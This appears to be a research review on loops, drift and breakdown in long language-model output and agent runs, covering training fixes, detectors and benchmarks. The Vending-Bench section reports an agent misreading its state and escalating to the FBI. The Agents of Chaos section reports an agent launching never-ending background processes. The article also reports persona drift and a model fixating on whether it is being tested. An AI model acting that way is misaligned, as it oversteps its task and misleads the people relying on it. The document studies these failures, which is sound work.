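$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$$

The target term penalizes only changes outside a set range in the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives. The nontarget term penalizes any change in the logits of all other tokens.

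In tests on Gemma 3 12B, FTPO removed 83 to 92 percent of the unwanted phrases, and writing quality stayed within 1 percent of the original. DPO on the same single-token examples removed 80 to 82 percent and lowered writing quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored the writing quality.

### Antidoom

In July 2026, Liquid AI published Antidoom, which applies FTPO to the point where a loop begins. It works as follows:

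1. The model answers difficult mathematics and programming prompts at a low temperature, which produces many loops.
2. A detector finds each loop, using the four-copy rule described earlier.
3. The first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token.
4. The model's other probable tokens at that position become the alternatives, up to 20 of them, after a filter removes very short tokens and stray symbols.
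5. The software evens out how often each token occurs in the data. Otherwise a few frequent ones such as "Wait" and "So" would dominate, and suppressing them too strongly harms the model's reasoning.
6. FTPO training raises the alternatives above the rejected token.

For a model with 2.6 billion parameters, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight processors, and training took one to two hours on a single processor.

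In these data, the token that most often started a loop was "the" (11.4 percent of loops), followed by "So" (4.5), "Alternatively" (3.2), "Wait" (2.6) and "But" (2.5). *Circular Reasoning* emphasized words of hesitation such as "Wait" and "But", yet those two started only about 5 percent of loops here. Raw counts favor common words, so they do not show which tokens are unusually likely to start a loop.

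The share of looping answers fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent on an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9 to 1 percent on Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Scores on standard tests rose for both models. Liquid AI attributes its model's gain entirely to the reduction in looping, because the model learns nothing new about mathematics or programming from the training data. This explanation is plausible, and one could test it by comparing scores before and after training only on problems where the original model did not loop. All of these results come from Liquid AI's own tests.

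The high temperatures commonly recommended for reasoning models may help largely by reducing loops, rather than by helping them explore more solutions, at least in these two small models. Before the training, the LFM model's scores rose with temperature as its loops became rarer. Afterwards, both models scored best with greedy or nearly greedy decoding and did worse near a temperature of 1. The LZ penalty results are consistent with this explanation, since greedy decoding did not reduce accuracy once the loops were gone.

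Liquid AI stops training when the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35 percent of the examples. Stopping there typically cut loop rates from 20–30 percent to 1–2 percent, while longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even with this stopping point, the first round can expose other tokens that start loops elsewhere, so the company sometimes repeats the procedure on the retrained model.

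## Loss of coherence and topic drift in very long output

A long text can fail to make sense even if it has no loops. A text has local coherence if each sentence follows sensibly from those just before it, and global coherence if the whole keeps to one subject, plot or argument. In topic drift, a text loses global coherence but keeps local coherence.

In *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) had two small models continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* for 10,000 words or tokens (the paper does not specify which). Near the end of one text generated at a temperature of 1, a speaker explained that "every one of us has a right to decide when we're old." The surrounding sentences fit together but had no obvious connection to a whaling voyage. At 0.1, another text was still about the sea but only repeated that something was "in the act of devouring"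 a man, a whale or a ship. At 2.8, even single sentences stopped making sense.

### Entropy that falls and entropy that climbs

Entropy falls almost to zero in a loop, but it climbs when text turns into word salad. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured this climb in four models. They started each model with some human text, let it continue by plain sampling, and calculated the entropy of the 700th word. The table expresses the results as perplexities. (An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.)

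| Model | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity at word 700 of its own text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM trained on Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer trained on Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For a well-calibrated model, the two columns would match.

A model can predict human text very well and still drift in long output. Suppose a model writes perfectly, except that at each word it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This flaw raises its perplexity on human text by only about 0.1 percent, but after 1,000 words, 63 percent of its own texts have become random.

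Braverman and colleagues used an example of this kind to show how little next-word accuracy guarantees. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error per word, $M$ the size of the vocabulary and $T$ the length of the text. After a small technical adjustment to the model, the gap between its loss on human text and the entropy of its own text is at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right).$$

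With an error of 0.001, 1,000 words and a vocabulary of $M = 50{,}000$, the limit is about 15.3. The entropy of a word cannot exceed $\log M$, or 10.8, so the limit excludes no possible value. The theorem is consistent with severe drift but does not predict it. The evidence that drift happens comes from the measurements.

In theory, applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts, instead of single words, would remove the mismatch. That would require a sum over every possible text, so the researchers proposed a correction that looks one word ahead. For each candidate word, it calculates how uncertain the model would be about the next word, and it lowers the probability of candidates that lead to high uncertainty. In the Penn Treebank LSTM, this lowered the perplexity of long generated text by almost 20 points.

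The sample texts also improved. In one press release written by an uncorrected transformer, the company Bluepoint Games became BlueKai and later BlueMountain, and moved from Vancouver to Redwood City. The corrected model wrote two fairly consistent sentences and stopped. But the researchers had picked openings that the uncorrected model had continued at unusual length, so these samples favor the correction.

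Larger models have not solved the problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found that entropy still climbed over outputs of up to 1,024 tokens. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the mismatch with human text shrank roughly in proportion to model size to the power −0.05, so making a model ten times as large reduced the mismatch by only about 11 percent. For program code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size halved it.

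Their explanation is that a model derails when it writes something it saw only once in training. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law with coefficient $\alpha$, the chance of writing such a word after training on $m$ words is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

Prose has an $\alpha$ of about 1, which makes the exponent zero, so more data barely helps. Code has an $\alpha$ of about 1.5 and an exponent of −1/3. These predictions are close to the measurements, though three datasets are too few to establish the link.

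Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, to below the human level in the largest models. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect, and both reduced diversity. The lower entropy may be why current chatbots can write at length without becoming incoherent. It is also consistent with *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), in which generated texts became more compressible as they got longer and human texts did not. Cao and colleagues proved that a model could in principle match human entropy without losing diversity by looking ahead to the whole remaining text, but their procedure is too slow to use.

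Average entropy can hide failures, because a collection that is half loops and half nonsense could have a normal average.

### Correlations between distant words

Words in human text are statistically related even when they are far apart. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds these relationships at distances of more than 1,000 characters. They weaken roughly as a power law, falling by the same factor each time the distance doubles. Under exponential decay, they would fall by the same factor with every additional word and soon vanish.

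In physics, power laws often appear at a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, argue that language models have a critical point too. They generated texts with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, labeled each word with its part of speech, and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicted another later in the text.

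| Temperature | Correlation as distance grows | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Levels off above zero | Repetitive |
| 1 | Falls as distance to the power −0.2 | Closest to human text |
| 1.6 | Falls faster | Incomprehensible |

At a temperature of 1, the correlation over 1,000 words is still 63 percent of the correlation over 100. At temperatures below about 1, the total correlation kept growing with the length of the text, but above 1 it leveled off. The researchers take this change as evidence of a phase transition. They found similar behavior in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models of five other languages.

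They also point out that the model's perplexity on human text was lowest at a temperature of about 1. This adds little evidence for a critical point there, because training minimizes the loss at a temperature of 1 whether or not it is a critical point.

Researchers disagree about where the transition happens. Mikhaylovskiy found that periodic text ends abruptly at about 0.8 and cites an earlier study by Bahamondes that put the transition in GPT-2 at about 0.1.

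*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) uses an artificial language to show that a power law does not require a critical temperature. Each text grows from a single symbol that produces two more, each of which produces two more, until there are 1,024 tokens. The researchers could calculate the exact probability of every next token, so training errors did not affect the results. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested.

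This happens because doubling the distance between two tokens typically moves their nearest common ancestor in the tree up by one level. If the correlation halves with each level, it also halves with each doubling of distance, which is a power law. Kühn and Rosenow did not test a trained model, and their language has nothing like the self-reinforcement that sustains loops. Real models could therefore still have a phase transition, but power-law correlations alone are weak evidence for one.

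In longer texts that Mikhaylovskiy generated with small models at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, correlations in word meaning followed a power law over distances of up to about 2,000 words, then disappeared. This suggests how far coherence can extend in such models, but the measure reflects shared vocabulary, so a text could show these correlations and still contradict itself.

Stronger long-range dependence is not necessarily better. The Hurst exponent measures how long a stretch of unusually predictable or surprising text tends to last, and a value of 0.5 means no long-range dependence. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) gives a median of 0.70 for human language. In *A Tale of Two Structures*, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) compared over 240,000 generated articles with matching human ones. Text from base models at a temperature of 1 tended to have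 higher exponents than human text, which the researchers associate with lower quality, and larger models came closer to the human values. The researchers cut every text to 400 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about very long output.

### Does success fall exponentially with length?

There is a simple argument that long output is bound to fail. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. At 99 percent per step, the chance of an error-free output is 37 percent after 100 steps and 0.004 percent after 1,000. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed."

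Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out its two assumptions: every step has the same, independent chance of success, and the model never corrects an error. Even then, the number of errors grows only in proportion to length. What changes exponentially is the chance of having none. The same formula also means that small improvements matter a great deal. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$ is

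$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of 50 percent, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent.

The researchers tested the first assumption with a task that required almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, rather than staying constant.

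Sinha and colleagues tested whether length or earlier mistakes caused the decline by replacing the models' previous answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too.

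Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains them to get the right result instead of continuing a pattern. Another is that the software removes their earlier chains of thought, so they work out each turn from scratch. Removing earlier turns also helped ordinary models, while asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

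The second assumption, that errors are permanent, matters even more. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, returns with probability $r$ per step. The table shows how likely it is to be on track at a given step.

| Step | r = 0 | r = 1% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

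Any chance of recovery stops the exponential decline, although a low one still leaves the model off track much of the time.

There is good evidence that models can recover. In tests by He and colleagues, writing improved again after a scrambled passage. Pipis and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, with greedy decoding, made substantial progress from a point just before its student model fell into its final loop. Mikhaylovskiy saw gibberish turn back into readable text, though it later decayed again. However, a model may regain local coherence without returning to its original topic.

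Reasoning models also complete far longer tasks than the pessimistic argument might suggest. When Sinha and colleagues asked models for a whole sum in one turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5 would have needed about 99.99 percent accuracy at each step to do this. The result does not show how much of GPT-5's accuracy came from avoiding errors and how much from correcting them.

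### Drift in conversations

Recovery seems harder when a model has filled gaps in a request with its own guesses. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asked how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user mentioned only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

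Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39 percent lower than with complete instructions. The models' best results fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. Models often answered too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those answers.

The researchers also tried repeating the user's information. The table shows GPT-4o's average scores on four of the six tasks.

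| How the user gave the information | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with a full summary at the end | 76.6 |

Even with the full summary, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received all the pieces in one message. The information was the same, so the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, must have lowered the score.

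Length alone cannot explain the problem, because splitting instructions over just two turns already lowered performance. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others, which seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning prevents self-conditioning. The tasks may explain the difference. Keeping a running total requires no guessing, whereas a model given a partial request has to distinguish the user's details from those it made up. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

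Even when a model stays on topic, it can gradually depart from the character its developer or user specified, which is called persona drift. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who identified a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis," along which models drift in long conversations. This drift was especially noticeable when the conversation turned to the model itself or involved a vulnerable user.

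Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They compared the replies by their embeddings after subtracting the average for each topic, so the remaining differences mostly reflected how the models argued. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved toward an end state characteristic of that model. For each of the eight models compared, the squared distance to the nearest other model's end states was 1.5 to 4.1 times the typical squared distance among its own. The pattern remained when both copies had a neutral role, so the debate format did not cause it.

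In debates between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners toward its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. How far a model drifts in conversation therefore depends partly on its partner.

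## Loops in long agent runs

An agent works in a cycle. A language model receives the task and the history so far and generates a tool call, such as a search or a command that runs a test. A program called the harness carries out the call and adds the result to the history. The cycle repeats with the longer history until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops the run.

Many harnesses send the model the whole history at every step, which makes long runs expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 1.3 million tokens in 50 steps and about 5 million in 100 steps.

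A long agent run can loop in three ways. The model can repeat text within one step, as in the chain of thought with a thousand copies of "are". It can also repeat an action across steps while the text of each step looks normal, so a detector that checks one output at a time misses the loop. Finally, the program around the model may lack a stopping rule, so the cycle continues whether or not the model repeats itself.

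### Programs without a stopping rule

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent's source code for cycles that might never end. One example is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty response, the program added the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and called the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

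The researchers used the tool to scan 6,549 agent projects. It reported 74 possible faults, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common were unlimited retries after an error (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). The reviewers read the code but did not run it, so the study doesn't show how often these cycles get out of control in practice. It also can't show how many faults the tool missed.

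The main frameworks for building agents offer limits, such as a maximum number of turns. Developers sometimes leave them out, disable them or attach them to the wrong part of the program. For example, a limit of 10 turns doesn't stop an agent that runs inside an endless retry loop, because every attempt gets another 10 turns.

### Repeated calls

The most detailed study of repeated actions comes from Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a project by researchers at Google and several universities. They count a step as looping if the agent makes a call it has already made and gets the same result. If $a_t$ is the call at step $t$ and $o_t$ is its result, step $t$ loops when

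$$(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t.$$

The two steps can be far apart. A repeated call with a new result doesn't count, because checking something again can be useful. A run counts as looping if it has even one looping step, a much weaker requirement than the 20 copies that Pipis and colleagues required in chains of thought.

Their main test, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks that take many tool calls. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It ran the same search for an unvisited server three times and got the same position each time, because it didn't mark that server as visited until later in the run.

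Long histories may not fit in the context window, so many harnesses replace older steps with a summary. The researchers did this once the history passed 4,096 tokens for the Qwen and Llama models and 1,400 for Gemini. The table shows the percentage of runs that looped.

| Model | Full history | Summarized history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
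| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 34.3 |

Summaries made loops more common in every model here except Llama. The limits are far below the context windows of current models, so the rates themselves are weak evidence of how often agents loop in everyday use.

The paper's main text reports a larger increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.9-fold. That figure compares all the full-history runs with only the runs long enough to need a summary, and long runs loop more anyway. On the same tasks, the looping rate rose 1.9-fold, from 33.1 to 61.9 percent.

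### What the record of a call does

To find out why summaries lead to loops, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from CodeGym runs and either kept or deleted the record of the agent's latest call and its result. Qwen3-8B immediately repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and in 48.8 percent without it.

The record of an earlier tool call makes an identical call less likely, unlike self-reinforcement in text, where an earlier copy makes the next one more likely. But the experiment varied the record of only one call, so it doesn't show what happens once a history contains a dozen identical calls.

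Missing records of earlier calls explain only part of the looping. When the harness summarized the history, 25.2 percent of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context, close to the 29.0 percent that looped with the full history. Another 32.1 percent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarized.

More careful summaries did not solve the problem. When the summary included a list of the agent's past actions, 62.7 percent of runs still looped. This is surprising, because in another test a one-line note about a call discouraged repeats almost as well as the original record. The model writes its own summaries and may leave some calls off the list, which could explain the difference.

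### Training on the agent's own loops

DeLoop is also the name of the researchers' training method. Like Antidoom, it takes its training examples from the model's own loops, but it works on whole actions instead of single tokens. It builds each example as follows:

1. Find a looping step in one of the agent's runs.
2. Use the repeated call as the rejected action.
3. Use the first later action that is a different call and doesn't loop as the preferred action.
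4. Pair both with the history just before the repeated call.

In the server task, the repeated search is the rejected action, and marking the server as visited is the preferred one. The model learns from these pairs through DPO, the preference training described earlier. The method needs no correct answers, and 83 percent of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed. The table shows results with summarized histories.

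| Model | Runs that loop | After training | Tasks solved | After training | Steps per task | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 15.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% | 17.5 | 5.7 |

Both halves of each pair matter. When Qwen3-8B learned only to imitate the preferred actions, 37.7 percent of its runs still looped.

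Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but this doesn't explain the whole improvement. In Qwen3-8B, the share of sixth to tenth steps that looped fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent.

The trained model often avoids a loop by ending the task with an answer. When researchers tested it at 250 points where the untrained model had looped, it did this in 24.0 percent of cases, up from 3.6 percent. It took the action that had originally broken the loop in about 20 percent of cases, roughly the same as before.

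Finishing early did not make the answers worse. On the 164 tasks that the trained model finished within four steps on average, the trained and untrained models both solved 30.1 percent, but the trained model took 2.7 steps and the untrained one took 13.0. However, an agent can also avoid loops by doing almost nothing. With a higher learning rate, 0.7 percent of runs looped, but the agent took 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3 percent.

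### Do loops cause failure?

Runs that loop fail more often. With summarized histories, Qwen3-8B failed 84.9 percent of runs with loops and 67.7 percent of runs without them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 47.6 percent and 11.7 percent, respectively. But a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure, so the gap alone doesn't show that loops cause failures.

The training results allow a rough test of whether loops caused the gaps in success. If loops caused the entire 17-point gap for Qwen3-8B, reducing the share of looping runs by 51 percentage points should have raised success by about 0.51 × 17, or 9 points, but success rose by 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, the gap was 23 points and the share of looping runs fell by 31 points. The expected gain was therefore about 7 points, and the actual gain was 7.2.

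In the smaller model, loops seem to be mostly a sign that a run is going badly. The larger model may be better able to use the steps it saves by not looping. But the result for the trained 14-billion-parameter model comes from a single run through 300 tasks, and the training may have helped in ways other than reducing loops. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other kinds of tasks, success on CodeGym rose to 31.3 percent, although 55.3 percent of runs still looped.

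A reinforcement learning experiment further supports the idea that loops cause failure. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. One copy lost a small amount of reward whenever it got a result it had already seen in that run. After 100 training steps, 37 percent of its actions produced a repeated result, compared with 59 percent for the other copy. It also found the object it needed in 88 percent of runs, compared with 77 percent, and completed more tasks.

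With longer training, the method solved 94.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7 percent for GiGPO, an established method. Repetitive steps fell from 45.3 to 11.5 percent. On WebShop, an online shopping test, success rose from 65.0 to 78.3 percent, but repetitive steps fell only from 43.3 to 40.8 percent, so most of that gain probably came from something other than reduced repetition.

### Breakdowns in a simulated business

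An agent can also get stuck without repeating a call. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. At each step, the agent could see the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and save notes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once ended with $844. But every model had runs that went wrong. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so it couldn't stock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, emailed a "final notice" that the business was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. It later said the business was dead and "now solely a law enforcement matter," according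 to The Decoder.

This is fixation, because the agent kept returning to the same supposed emergency in new words. Its emails and searches differed, so a detector for identical tool calls could miss most of the breakdown. Other agents stopped working, including OpenAI's o3-mini, which spent long periods only waiting for the next day.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when breakdowns happened and when the context window filled up. They take this as a sign that memory limits were not the cause. But after the window fills, older messages keep dropping out for the rest of the run, so lost information could still have contributed.

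Newer models do much better on a harder version that lasts a full simulated year. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, and the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of decline. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three more models averaged between $9,235 and $14,428. Vending-Bench 2 also has better tools for notes and reminders, which may explain part of the improvement.

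Agents may still fixate in milder ways. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 kept asking whether it was being tested. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a setup and customer complaints as test questions. It was in fact being tested. The model also placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth, but the report doesn't establish that its suspicion caused this.

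### Conversations with no end

Two agents can also keep each other going. For Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail on a private server. The agents could send messages, edit files and run commands. One researcher made four attempts to cause an endless loop:

- **A check with an end.** The researcher asked an agent called Ash to check for changed files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
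- **A check without an end.** Ash had to keep updating a file and monitoring it. It started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete.
- **A conversation.** Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but sorted this out after about six minutes.
- **A relay.** Each agent had to answer the other's messages and add a question. They were still talking at least nine days later.

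In the relay, the agents did what the researcher had asked, but the request set no stopping point. This fault resembles the missing limits that IAL-Scan looks for, but it was in the instructions rather than the code. The agents didn't just repeat themselves, and went on to design a protocol for working together. Their conversation used about 60,000 tokens, fewer than some reasoning models use on a single mathematics problem.

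The researchers had tried this on purpose after a scare in which two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange and their owner shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

### Detecting a breakdown from tool use

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose an automatic test for what they call a meltdown, in which an agent starts to loop, contradict itself or invent results. The test looks at which tools the agent has used in its last five calls. If $p_t(i)$ is the share of those calls that went to tool $i$, the entropy is

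$$H(t) = -\sum_i p_t(i) \log p_t(i).$$

The test reports a meltdown when the entropy is above a set threshold and has also risen sharply over the last five steps. With natural logarithms, some example values are:

| Last five tools | Entropy |
|---|---|
| read, read, read, read, read | 0 |
| read, write, read, write, read | 0.67 |
| read, search, write, run, read | 1.33 |

The test therefore detects disorder but not simple loops. An agent that makes the same call forever has an entropy of 0 and never triggers the test. If the agent escapes the loop and tries several other tools, the entropy jumps, and the test may report a meltdown just as the agent recovers. The formula also leaves out what the agent asks each tool to do, so reading five different files gives the same entropy as reading one file five times.

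This weakens one of the paper's main findings. Across 23,392 runs by 10 open models, the strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19 percent. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models' more ambitious strategies. But a model that uses more tools in more varied ways would also trigger the test more often without breaking down. Someone would have to check a sample of the flagged runs by hand to distinguish these explanations.

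### Limits, stuck detectors and blockers

A limit on the number of steps is the simplest protection. It caps how long any loop can run, provided it covers the whole cycle, but it doesn't help the agent finish the task. A tight limit also cuts off long runs that are going well.

A stuck detector looks for repeated actions. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has one that reacts when the same action returns the same result four times in a row, so the three identical searches in the server task would not trigger it.

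Chen and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3-8B with summarized histories. One of them, a blocker, refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. The loop rate for this remedy counts the calls the blocker refused.

| Remedy | Runs that loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
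| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Have the model critique itself when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |
| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Ending stuck runs lowered success slightly, which suggests that some of them would have recovered. Sampling and the repetition penalty both reduce loops in text, but here they made repeated calls more common. They also raised success, which is further evidence that loops were not the main reason this model failed.

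The blocker prevented nearly all repeated calls from running, but the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3 percent of tasks, compared with 69.8 percent without the blocker, and used about as many tokens. A blocker can also do harm, because it refuses a call before anyone knows whether the result has changed. In the untrained agent's runs, 30 percent of repeated calls returned something new.

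The blocker works better when combined with training. With both, the agent ran a looping call in 1.3 percent of tasks and solved 27.7 percent, but these figures come from a single run of the test.

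## Verbatim loops and recurring themes compared

The two agents that kept a relay going for nine days were told to continue. Conversations between copies of one model can settle into a pattern without such an instruction, often returning to the same subject or mood. Researchers call these patterns attractors, a term from the mathematics of repeated processes. In a mechanical attractor, tokens or actions recur, while in a thematic attractor, subjects, moods or styles recur in varied wording.

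### Fixed points, cycles and basins

Suppose a rule $f$ turns each state of a system into the next one, so that $x_{n+1} = f(x_n)$. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. A cycle of length $k$ is a series of $k$ states that the system passes through before returning to the first. A fixed point or cycle is an attractor if nearby states move toward it, and its basin is the set of starting states that end up there. For example, repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians leads from any number to about 0.739, which is its own cosine. Every number is in this fixed point's basin.

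These definitions don't fit a language model exactly, because its state is the whole text so far, which never recurs while the context window is filling up. Tracking a summary of the state, such as the last ten tokens or the embedding of the latest reply, avoids this problem. The choice of summary affects what counts as an attractor. For example, a conversation that keeps returning to cosmic unity in new words never repeats its last ten tokens, but the embeddings of its replies may hardly change.

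Plain sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so a model could leave any loop at any step. For a random process, an attractor therefore has to mean a region that the process enters from many starting points and seldom leaves. If the chance of leaving is $\varepsilon$ at each step, the average stay is $1/\varepsilon$ steps.

That chance can fall as the context fills with copies. Suppose it is 1/4 after the first copy, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third, and so on. The probability of never leaving is then

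$$\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Half of these loops would last forever, even though each step has some chance of ending them. If that chance stayed at 1/4, every loop would eventually end. In the experiments on self-reinforcement, the probability of a repeated sentence rose and then leveled off, so real loops under plain sampling are probably long-lived rather than permanent.

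An ending is an attractor if different starting points lead to it and the process returns to it after a disturbance. Similar endings alone do not establish this. If all the conversations open with nearly the same prompt, the prompt may explain why they end alike.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic described the best-known thematic case in May 2025, in the system card (a published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom." Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and then to mutual gratitude. By the thirtieth turn, most had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called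 this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had emerged without intentional training. Because the prompts were similar, these conversations are weak evidence that many different starting points lead to this state. Automated safety tests are better evidence, because they gave the model specific tasks, some of them harmful. About 13 percent of those conversations reached the same state within 50 turns.

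Later Claude models ended their conversations differently. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, each starting with a variant of "You may act freely in this open-ended context."

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
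| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The bliss pattern disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The set-up was the same for every model, so it cannot explain why one generation wrote about cosmic unity and another about saying goodbye. Conversations in all the generations lost direction. Some began with a small shared task, but within a few turns the models abandoned it and then tried to end the exchange or drifted into repetition.

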